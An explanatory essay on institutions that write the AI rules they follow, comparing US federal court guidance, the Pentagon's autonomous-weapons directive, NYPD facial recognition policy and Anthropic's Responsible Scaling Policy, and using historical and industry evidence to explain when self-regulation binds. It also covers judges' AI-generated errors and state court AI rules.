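# Institutions that write the AI rules they follow: when self-governance fails and when it works

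## Who writes AI rules for themselves

Many institutions that use artificial intelligence also write the rules for using it. The US federal courts advise their own judges on chatbots, and the Pentagon decides which of its weapons may pick targets without a human operator. Police departments decide when detectives may run a photograph through face-matching software. AI companies publish the safety policies meant to restrain them.

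A self-governing deployer is an institution that writes the rules for its own use of AI and must follow them. "Use" here includes building, testing and releasing a system as well as operating it. Some of these rules are guidance, which recommends conduct but sets no consequence for ignoring it, while binding rules require conduct and name someone who can act on a breach.

A deployer that writes its own AI rules can change them without asking a competitor, unlike a company policed by an industry association. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, writes rules for them and can fine or expel them, and a brokerage cannot remove a rule it dislikes.

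Regulators write rules for other people, but one institution can be both a regulator and a self-governing deployer, depending on whose conduct is at issue. The federal judiciary governs itself when it advises judges on using ChatGPT in their own work. It also regulates lawyers, whom judges can sanction for filings that fall below the standards of civil procedure. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the judiciary's administrative agency, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it knew of judges who had acted on filings where the use of AI was in question.

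A company that is legally required to write and publish its own rules is a less clear case of self-governance. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but leaves much of the content to them. Such a company still governs itself in deciding what its rules contain, but it cannot choose to have no rules or keep them secret, and where the statute carries a penalty, it is no longer the only judge of whether it has broken them.

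### Four cases

The federal courts sent interim guidance on AI to all judges and judiciary staff on July 31, 2025. An advisory task force of judges, court executives and staff had drafted it. The Administrative Office described it as "general, non-technical suggestions", including a caution against delegating case decisions to AI. The judiciary had still not published the text by September 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed in InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026). By then the 24-member task force had identified more than 60 questions about AI in the courts and made 30 recommendations.

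The Pentagon governs its autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from a human operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Which category a weapon falls into depends partly on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defence company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but whose operator reportedly makes the final decision to strike. An armed force that writes a rule for autonomous weapons therefore also has some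 say in which of its weapons count as autonomous.

Police departments write policies on facial recognition. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and returns possible matches, which trained staff then examine. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) has used the technology since 2011 and searches a collection of arrest and parole photographs. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a possible match is only a lead, and detectives need other evidence before they make an arrest.

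AI companies write frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The version history on Anthropic's website lists eight versions as of May 2026 (Anthropic, 2023).

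The table below shows who holds which power in each case. The NYPD represents police departments and Anthropic represents AI companies, though others differ in the details. A waiver is a decision to suspend a rule in a case it covers. The Pentagon row uses the 2023 text of the directive and the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which requires the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress of waivers.

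| Case | Who writes the rule | Who must follow it | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal courts: interim guidance on AI | An advisory task force of judges and court staff | It addresses all judges and staff, but as suggestions | The judiciary | Nobody needs to, since users can decline a suggestion | Users verify their own AI output; the judiciary has announced no separate checker | No announced consequence |
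| Pentagon: Directive 3000.09 | The Department of Defense | All parts of the department, including the combatant commands | The department, on its own or on the President's order | The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need | Senior officials before development and again before fielding; weapons testers; Congress receives notice of waivers within 30 days | No consequence stated in the directive |
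| Police: NYPD facial recognition policy | The department, under a city law that requires a policy | NYPD personnel | The department, within the limits of city law | Three top officials together can allow a search outside the usual photo collection | Fellow examiners, supervisors, integrity officers, Internal Affairs | Administrative and potentially criminal penalties for misuse |
| AI company: Anthropic's RSP | The company | The company and its staff | The company | The company, which can also amend the text | Staff who report noncompliance; a company trust that can request outside review of Risk Reports | The company has disclosed shortfalls; a fine needs a statute such as SB 53 |

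The trust in the last row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created and which elects part of its board. Risk Reports are Anthropic's periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models.

A rulebook that requires many approvals does not necessarily penalize people who skip them. The Pentagon has the most elaborate procedure of the four, with three senior officials signing off before a weapon is developed and three before it is fielded, but its directive contains no sanction for skipping these steps. Military discipline and the law of war still apply. The NYPD's policy is the only one of the four with explicit penalties for individual employees, and the department itself investigates allegations of misuse.

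### A city council and its police

Suppose a city council passes an ordinance on how its police may use facial recognition. If the council and the police count as separate institutions, neither is a self-governing deployer, because the council wrote the rule but only the police run the searches.

A useful test for self-regulation is whether the body that wants to use the technology can change the rule without anyone else's consent. A police department cannot repeal a city ordinance, so by this test the ordinance is not self-regulation, even though the department and the council that passed it belong to the same city government. If belonging to the same government were enough, every statute that binds a government agency would count as self-regulation, and the term would no longer be useful.

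City law and the NYPD's own rules both govern how the department uses facial recognition. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, a New York City law, requires the NYPD to publish a policy on its surveillance tools, and the department revised its facial recognition policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to that law. But the department itself drew up the list of six permitted purposes and wrote the clause that lets three of its own top officials decide on any use the policy does not address.

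The same test helps with the Pentagon, which answers to both the President and Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Because the President commands the department, a rewrite on his orders keeps the rule inside the executive branch. Congress is outside that branch, and that same month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would put the directive's review process into statute, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. The Pentagon would then still conduct the reviews, but it could no longer abolish them by itself.

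### An AI company that uses its own model

An AI company looks more like a manufacturer than a deployer because it builds models for other people, but it also uses them itself. Anthropic's policy has included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the company's own laboratory is an obvious place to use such a model. Self-governance is purest when employees run a model on the company's code and experiments, because the company is then supplier, user and rule-writer, and no customer is in a position to notice a problem. Decisions to train or release a model are also self-governance, because the framework restrains the company's own conduct.

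Limits that a company places on its customers do not count as rules it writes for itself. In February and March 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions". A single weapon could fall under both Anthropic's limits and Directive 3000.09, which is the Pentagon's rule for itself.

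### Why institutions write their own rules

Institutions write their own AI rules partly because they have the expertise. The people who run a system are often the first to learn that a rule about it does not work. Anthropic's original policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that a result would still hold after a sixfold increase in a model's scale. After a year, the company reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, and it updated the policy to say so. A legislature would have struggled to discover this from outside or to dispute it, so expertise is a clearer reason to consult the institution than to let it decide alone.

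Insiders can also be wrong about their own tools. The NYPD stated in a draft of its policy that facial recognition software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. It deleted the statement after public comments, citing a lack of standard definitions. Modern face-matching software does use machine learning, so the comments led to a more accurate policy.

Speed also matters, and the courts' task force worked faster than the federal judiciary's committee on evidence rules. The task force was set up in 2025 and had issued guidance by the end of that July. The committee took up AI-generated evidence in 2023, but its proposed rule on machine-generated opinion evidence did not reach public comment until August 2025. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving toward shelving the judiciary's AI rulemaking project.

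An institution that can write a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly. The White House memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the military's adoption of AI. A week after it appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether a 90-day rewrite allowed enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. Gallego could question the Secretary but could not delay the new text.

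Secrecy is easier to justify for some institutions than for others. A public rulebook for weapons could show an adversary how to defeat them, so Congress allows the Pentagon's waiver notices to include a classified annex. AI companies have a similar reason to withhold the details of how they protect their models from theft. The federal courts' reason for keeping general, non-technical suggestions unpublished is less clear. The judiciary of England and Wales, by contrast, has published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers how judges use AI and what safeguards apply.

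Constitutional independence is mainly a reason for courts to write their own AI rules. If Congress or the President dictated how judges work through a case, they could influence the outcome. The Administrative Office gives the independence of the courts as one aim of the guidance. This is a good argument for letting judges write the rules on judging, but it does not explain why those rules should be optional, since a judiciary could bind its own members. The argument also does not extend to the other institutions, because the US Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces, and police departments and private companies are subject to ordinary legislation.

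Often, though, an institution writes its own rule because nobody else has written one. Anthropic published its policy two years before California enacted SB 53, and said it hoped to offer other companies an example. The Pentagon's central requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft would partly define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it.

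That gap in the law is narrowing, though mostly in minor ways. Congress now requires notice when the Pentagon waives its directive, New York City requires its police to publish a policy, and California requires a framework from large AI developers. Under all three laws, the institutions still write their own rules.

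## Why a self-imposed rule may fail to bind

The argument against letting an institution write its own rules does not assume bad faith. It runs as follows:

1. A rule matters only when following it is costly, because otherwise the institution would act that way without a rule.
2. When following the rule is costly, its author has a motive to escape it.
3. The author controls the wording, the exceptions and the checking, so it also has the means to escape.
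4. The institution therefore escapes the rule in the cases where the rule would have mattered.

There are reasonable replies to all of this, but on the whole they better explain why an institution might not break its rule than why it would not change it.

### Rules that cost little to follow

A written rule can help even if it carries no penalty, because people sometimes break rules they do not know or work in organizations that are badly run. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments and firms can share the work of regulation, give the example of trucks that drive on the wrong side of the road. No trucking firm gains from this, so the usual explanation is incompetence. Similarly, a detective who does not know how often face-matching software returns the wrong person can learn from a policy that a match is only a lead.

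A training manual could do the same job, however. The harder cases are rules that stop an institution from doing something it wants to do, such as releasing a product on schedule or fielding a weapon during a war. Years of compliance while such a rule is easy to follow are weak evidence of what the institution will do when following it becomes hard.

### Reputation and professional norms

The most common reply is that an institution has a reputation to protect. Economists often illustrate this with loans to a king. If he repays this year, he can borrow again next year, and in many simple models that prospect is enough to make him repay.

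In *Constitutions and Commitment*, a study of seventeenth-century English government, North and Weingast (1989) accept this mechanism but describe conditions under which it fails. A ruler whose survival is at stake cares much less about future loans, so default becomes more tempting. Early modern rulers often defaulted under the strain of a major war. Some medieval rulers also turned on one group of lenders after finding a more plentiful source of money. A company may likewise care less about keeping its own rules when it expects a rival to overtake it, or when it has enough new customers to risk disappointing existing ones.

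Reputation also works only if outsiders find out what happened. Johnston points out in a Harvard working paper that if all companies have the same incentive to hide bad news and exaggerate good news, markets will not get the information they need. Private certification does not solve this problem, because someone then has to explain why the certifier is credible.

Professional norms, by contrast, can work when nobody is watching. According to Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation*, business executives regularly comply with laws even though the penalties are so small and unlikely that breaking the law would pay. The book also describes companies that refuse to fix prices, no matter how much refusing costs them. *Motivating Management* (2005), a study of corporate behaviour, calls the link between deterrence and compliance complex and questions the common assumption that firms are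 "amoral calculators".

This is good evidence that people follow rules for reasons other than fear, but it does not show that they will refuse to change those rules. An executive who would never break a law can campaign for its repeal with a clear conscience, and an officer who would never disobey a directive can likewise sign a waiver that the directive allows.

### Staff and lawmakers

Because an institution is made up of many people, the staff who apply its rules can hold its leaders to them. These staff often know more than any outsider. Braithwaite visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company where three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the employees knew in advance. A quality manager in the industry told Braithwaite about secretly adding weak samples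 to the laboratory's work to catch staff who recorded every batch as full strength.

Self-policing can also reach a larger share of firms than government inspection. In 1968 the association of American securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members. The following year the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government regulator, inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association.

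Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that companies may be more able than the government to police themselves but are not necessarily more willing, which they call the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. A company's inspectors can find a problem, but managers decide what to do about it and may be able to remove the inspectors. England's Stuart kings could dismiss judges at will. The Crown openly dismissed Chief Justice Coke in 1616–17 and Chief Justice Crew in 1627 for ruling against it, and North and Weingast report that this eventually produced judges who mostly supported the Crown. Staff therefore constrain leaders only where leaders cannot easily replace them.

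Fear of legislation also gives an institution a reason to keep its own rule, because lawmakers may impose a harsher one if it doesn't. This fear helps explain why institutions write such rules in the first place. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Nash finds that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

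It is less clear that the fear keeps the rules strict. Lawmakers may be busy, sympathetic to the institution or badly informed. They may also be satisfied as long as a policy exists, in which case a weakened policy protects the institution about as well as the original did.

### The cheapest way out

Suppose a rule requires an institution to delay a new system for testing, and the delay would mean a loss of 10 units. Breaking the rule carries a 0.2 chance of detection and a penalty of 30, so the expected loss is 6. Amending the rule would mean a loss of 4, mostly in staff time and bad publicity, and waiving it for this one system would mean a loss of 5. An institution that considers only these losses will amend the rule.

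Better detection can deter the institution from breaking the rule, but not from amending it, because the institution can announce an amendment openly. With a penalty of 30, breaking the rule costs more than complying if the chance of detection is above one in three. At a chance of 0.5, for example, breaking it costs 15. But the institution still does not comply, because amending the rule still costs only 4.

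Now suppose that an outside body must consent to any amendment, which raises the cost of amending to 12. The institution then uses the waiver, which costs 5. It complies only after waivers become expensive too.

| Option | At the start | Detection raised to 0.5 | Amendment also raised to 12 | Waiver also raised to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Break the rule | 6 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
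| Amend the rule | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Waive the rule | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Cheapest option | Amend | Amend | Waive | Comply |

In general, the institution complies only if

C < min(p × F, A, W),

where C is the cost of complying, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, A the cost of an amendment and W the cost of a waiver. If the text is merely advisory, F is zero, so ignoring it costs nothing however good the detection is. The federal courts' interim guidance on AI is of this type. An AI company can amend its own framework, the Pentagon's directive provides for waivers, and a police department may be the only body that could notice an improper search.

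The replies discussed above also fit this formula. Staff who speak up raise p. Professional norms add a cost to breaking the rule, whether or not the breach is detected. Reputation and the fear of legislation can raise all the costs on the right-hand side, but only to the extent that outsiders notice and object.

The last column of the table is still too optimistic in two respects. First, an institution bears the cost of an amendment once but the cost of compliance every time the rule applies. If the same situation arises twice, complying costs 20 and amending still costs 12. The rule therefore binds only if amending it costs more than all the future compliance the amendment would avoid, which is hard to achieve for a rule meant to last for years.

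Second, the cost of complying can rise while the other costs stay the same. Ayres and Braithwaite describe Viscusi and Zeckhauser's argument that when a government tightens a standard, compliance becomes much more expensive but the expected penalty hardly changes, so more firms risk the penalty. Beyond some point, a stricter standard can make overall performance worse. An emergency similarly raises the cost of complying, even when the standard hasn't changed. If the cost of the delay in the example rose to 40, every other option in the table would cost less than complying.

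### Credible commitment

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to keep it even after it becomes inconvenient. North and Weingast argue that a rule has very different effects depending on whether the ruler can readily revise it. A ruler can become credible by building a record of responsible behaviour, or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break the promise. North and Weingast have "very seldom observed" rulers becoming credible the first way, largely because financial pressure eventually led them to break their agreements.

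The Stuart kings got out of their commitments in most of the ways described in the example. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the interest, then refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown did not repay it until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to limit the number, but he then exceeded the limit, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

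The Crown also sold "dispensations" that excused particular people from a law. When the ordinary courts ruled against the king, he could often still win in the Star Chamber, a court that combined legislative, executive and judicial powers. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but the later Stuarts found other ways to encroach on their opponents' rights.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, several of these routes closed at about the same time. The Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament gained the right to audit spending. A judge could lose office only after a criminal conviction or by a decision of both houses. The removal of two kings within fifty years also made the threat to remove a third believable.

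Lenders responded by lending far more, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of that decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. Greater demand for loans alone should have raised rates, so North and Weingast take the fall as a sign that lenders saw much less risk.

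This is one country's history, and other things were changing. A war with France created the need to borrow, and the figures from before 1688 are rough. The later Stuarts had also borrowed more than a million pounds before they partly defaulted in 1672. Still, it is hard to explain why debt grew so much while interest rates fell so much unless lenders had come to trust the government more.

The comparison with institutions that use AI has important limits. Parliament represented wealth holders, including the kind of people who lent to the king, so those who stood to lose from a broken promise could veto the breach. Someone whom the police might wrongly arrest after a false face match has no veto over police policy. In return, Parliament agreed to provide the king with enough tax revenue, which let him fight his war. An AI company might win customers or investors by binding itself, but it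 is less obvious what a court or police department would gain.

### Enforced self-regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite propose enforced self-regulation as a way to use a firm's expertise without relying on its goodwill. The government requires each firm to write its own rules and can then enforce them against the firm.

Under this scheme, a company would write rules to suit its circumstances and submit them to a regulator. Public interest groups could comment, and the regulator would approve the rules or return them if they were too weak. The company would then set up and pay for its own inspection group. Government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent and tough enough, though they would still inspect small firms directly. Violating the approved rules would be an offence.

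One provision would require the head of the internal inspection group to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the group, and would make the head criminally liable for failing to do so. Managers could still reject the group's advice, but they could no longer hide this from the regulator.

Approval by a regulator also makes a company's rules harder to amend, at least if changes need approval too. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that the regulator could also write a default rule, which a firm can replace only by proposing an acceptable alternative. If the default is strict, a firm that wants a more convenient rule has to justify it.

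The scheme applies to single institutions better than most research on self-regulation does, because its authors designed it for individual firms instead of trade associations. They do not claim it is the best approach in most circumstances. It depends on a regulator that can tell a weak rule from a strong one, which may be difficult for a new technology. The regulator also needs authority over the institution. The law can provide such a regulator for AI companies, as California's SB 53 partly does, but no ordinary regulator has authority over the federal judiciary or the Pentagon.

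### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry provides a large test of self-regulation without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All its members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

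The codes required members to keep reducing their pollution but did not say by how much. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of the programme with non-members, using legally required emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

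Members of the programme tended to be larger and better known than other firms, and to pollute more than was typical for their size and sector. They improved no faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is weak evidence either way. It is safer to conclude only that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement.

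The industry as a whole did reduce its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Responsible Care may have contributed by drawing attention to the firms outside it, a possibility King and Lenox consider. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. But membership may have acted as a "smoke screen", as King and Lenox call it, making poor performers harder to tell from good ones.

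The programme later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

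These results apply only partly to a single institution. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A chemical firm could therefore neglect its own plants and still benefit from its competitors' efforts. An institution with its own rule has nobody else's efforts to rely on, which should make it more careful. But no association can expel it, and the smoke screen problem is just as serious, because outsiders see the same published policy whether or not anyone follows it.

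Studies of individual firms and plants are more directly relevant. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to international management standards. The firms chose how far to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. An outside body had written the standards, so the firms could not amend them and instead varied how closely they followed them.

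Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators monitored them heavily or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. This is compatible with the idea that regular inspection leads firms to keep their promises, while a direct threat leads them to make promises they do not mean.

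Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so asking a troubled institution to write a policy may not reform it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. Their evidence is the most relevant here because each facility made its own commitment. However, a detailed federal law already covered all of these facilities, and many uses of AI have no such law.

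Nuclear power is the main success story of self-governance. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to describe how poor safety was before the accident and how the institute helped improve it. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators.

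King and Lenox report that Rees also noted why the nuclear case differed from the chemical one. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business. The industry also faced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice chose to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

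*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a commission official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If that was accurate, the government put little pressure on the industry, and either the inspections worked with less pressure than King and Lenox suppose, or safety improved less than Rees believed. Interviews cannot settle this, and there were no non-members for comparison because all American nuclear operators joined the institute.

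AI companies are in a position partly like that of the nuclear operators, since a disaster at one could bring regulation on all of them. But they compete intensely, so a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not. Police departments and court systems have peers that could inspect them and face little competition, but a scandal in one city does not threaten to close police departments elsewhere. Their peers therefore have less reason to insist on tough inspections than nuclear operators did.

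## Advice or obligation: courts' AI rules for judges

The simplest way for an institution to avoid a burdensome rule is to write it as advice, as the US federal judiciary has done for its own judges' use of AI. Other court systems have written firmer rules for the same kind of work.

### Telling advice from obligation

Guidance and binding rules can look alike. The verbs are a useful clue, and California's rules of court define "must" as mandatory and "should" as expressing a preference or a nonbinding recommendation. But the word "must" doesn't make a text binding if the people who wrote it lack the authority to set rules. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) told American judges that a human must always verify what an AI tool produces. The five judges and one professor in the group spoke only for themselves, so their "must" was strong advice.

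A better test is whether the text specifies who can act on a breach and what they can do. Financial disclosure by federal judges passes this test, because a statute requires the reports and sets penalties for wilfully failing to file. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the judiciary's policymaking body, reported that 3,839 of the 3,873 people who had to file for 2024 through its old electronic system had done so by mid-December 2025. The judiciary's AI guidance doesn't require anyone to do anything, so nobody could produce a similar figure for compliance with it.

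Publication is a weaker sign of whether a rule is binding, because an unpublished rule can bind employees and a published one can be optional. But lawyers, the people most likely to complain when a judge departs from a rule, cannot do so if they have never seen it.

### The federal judiciary's interim guidance

The July 31, 2025 guidance is advice by all of these signs. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it recommends that users independently verify all AI output and take extreme care when using AI on novel legal questions. It encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools. It also recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed that recommendation.

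The firmest part is a reminder that judges and staff are accountable for all work they do with AI, which adds little because judges were already accountable for their orders.

A judiciary spokesperson declined a reporter's request for the text of the interim AI guidance, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. Most of what the public knows about the guidance comes from the Administrative Office's letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

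The Administrative Office called the guidance "temporary guideposts", but the judiciary has been slow to replace it. In March 2026 a committee of the Judicial Conference was considering whether to switch on generative AI in the legal research services the courts buy. It had begun consulting five other committees and postponed its decision until they replied. That September, Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said further recommendations could arrive within the next year, according to InternetUA. The Judicial Conference would then consider them, so the temporary guidance could last more than two years.

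For now, each of the 94 federal districts can choose its own approach to AI. "There are no standards right now," Judge Xavier Rodriguez of the Western District of Texas said in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*. The article describes some courts' unwritten policies as "don't ask, don't tell".

Advice does have advantages while judges are still learning what the tools can do. Rodriguez, who helped write the 2025 guidelines, tested AI on a case he had already decided in a 130-page ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported his estimate that AI could have helped him deliver a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. A strict national rule written in 2025 might have prevented this experiment.

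But Rodriguez's own staff must get his approval for any new AI tool and check all AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases. A judge can therefore encourage AI use and still set binding rules for it, and the judiciary as a whole could do the same.

### The Neals and Wingate orders

Two federal judges issued orders containing AI errors in the summer of 2025, shortly before the interim guidance came out. The incidents show what can happen when chambers rely on their own rules, but they are not evidence that the guidance failed.

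Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on June 30 in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Neals (2025) wrote in a letter explaining the incident that his chambers prohibited generative AI in research and drafting but had stated this policy only verbally. The intern's law school also prohibited it. Chambers then filed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks.

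CorMedix's lawyers noticed the errors and wrote to the court on July 22. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of their letter, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited, included quotations that were not in the decisions it credited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. Neals removed the opinion from the docket the next day, stating only that the court had entered it in error, and issued a new one on August 19.

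Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals replied that a footnote did. The sentence he quoted refers to a "preliminary draft opinion" that the court issued inadvertently and withdrew, but it does not mention that the draft contained invented quotations or that anyone had used AI.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on July 20 in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to Wingate (2025), a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. His chambers posted an early draft that had skipped review.

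The order misquoted a statute and named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case. It also cited declarations by four people who had no part in the case, MeriTalk reported. The defendants asked the court to correct the order, and Wingate replaced it on July 23. In a later order he described the mistakes as "clerical". He told Grassley that he had meant a failure to confirm information, not an error in legal reasoning.

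Both judges gave these explanations in October, after Grassley had written to them. They adopted different remedies:

- Neals put his ban in writing for all law clerks and interns and strengthened his review process. He described the ban as a stopgap until the Administrative Office adopts "formal, universal policies".
- Wingate did not announce a ban. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

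Wingate's remedy is probably the more reliable. Neals already had a mandatory rule, and the intern broke it without anyone in chambers noticing. Writing the rule down removes the excuse of not knowing about it, but doesn't help the judge tell whether a clerk has used ChatGPT at home. A missing printout of a cited case is easy to spot before the order goes out, and it exposes an invented case whether a chatbot or a clerk made it up.

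A ban is also hard to define. Neals noted that ordinary research tools now contain AI features that users cannot avoid, and both judges reported that their citation-checking software includes AI. Both ask their clerks to verify what it produces.

Lawyers who make such mistakes often face harsher treatment. Grassley's letter lists several examples, including a $5,000 sanction for a lawyer who cited eight nonexistent cases. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* reproduces a Senate speech in which he praised a New York federal judge who now requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they have personally checked their filings. Grassley encouraged judges to hold themselves to the same standard and warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary did not fix the problem.

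He also feared that the errors might never have been discovered if the parties had been unable to afford good lawyers. In one recent year, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals in the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. A prisoner representing himself may not have access to the databases that CorMedix's lawyers could use to look up a quotation.

### Firmer rules elsewhere

California's courts have a binding rule on generative AI, but it covers judges only in part. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) added Rule 10.430, effective September 1, 2025. Courts that did not prohibit generative AI had to adopt a policy on it by December 15. Hill (2025) explained in *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* that the rule applies to court staff in all their work, but to judges only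 in tasks outside their adjudicative role. When judges decide cases, Standard 10.80 applies instead, and it is advisory.

The rule does not define "adjudicative role", as ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* pointed out. The role clearly includes asking a chatbot to compare two legal arguments but not asking it to draft a speech. It is less clear whether the role includes using AI to decide which motions to hear first.

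This division is odd because a law clerk who uses AI to draft an order must follow the court's binding policy, while a judge who uses the same tool to draft the same order has only recommendations to follow. The rule would still have covered the people who used AI in the Neals and Wingate cases, because it defines court staff to include volunteers and anyone else working for the court.

California's disclosure duty is also narrow. A court's policy must require disclosure only when a work the court gives to the public consists entirely of AI output, so a few human edits may remove the duty. Standard 10.80 only suggests that judges consider disclosing their use of AI in deciding cases.

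New York's state courts apply the same interim AI policy to all judges and employees. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* (2025) reports that it took effect on October 10, 2025, the day the courts released it. The policy also covers personal devices when they are used for official work, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. Judges and employees may use only AI products that the court system has approved. This requirement is easier to check than a request for caution, at least on devices that the courts control, but it is much harder to check on a judge's own phone.

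The local courts of Washington, D.C., which are separate from the federal courts discussed above, also set mandatory limits. Under their July 2025 policy, users "may not delegate decision-making responsibilities to any AI tool". *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes mandatory training and a governance structure with five committees. Users are responsible for checking the accuracy of their own AI-assisted work, much as under the federal guidance.

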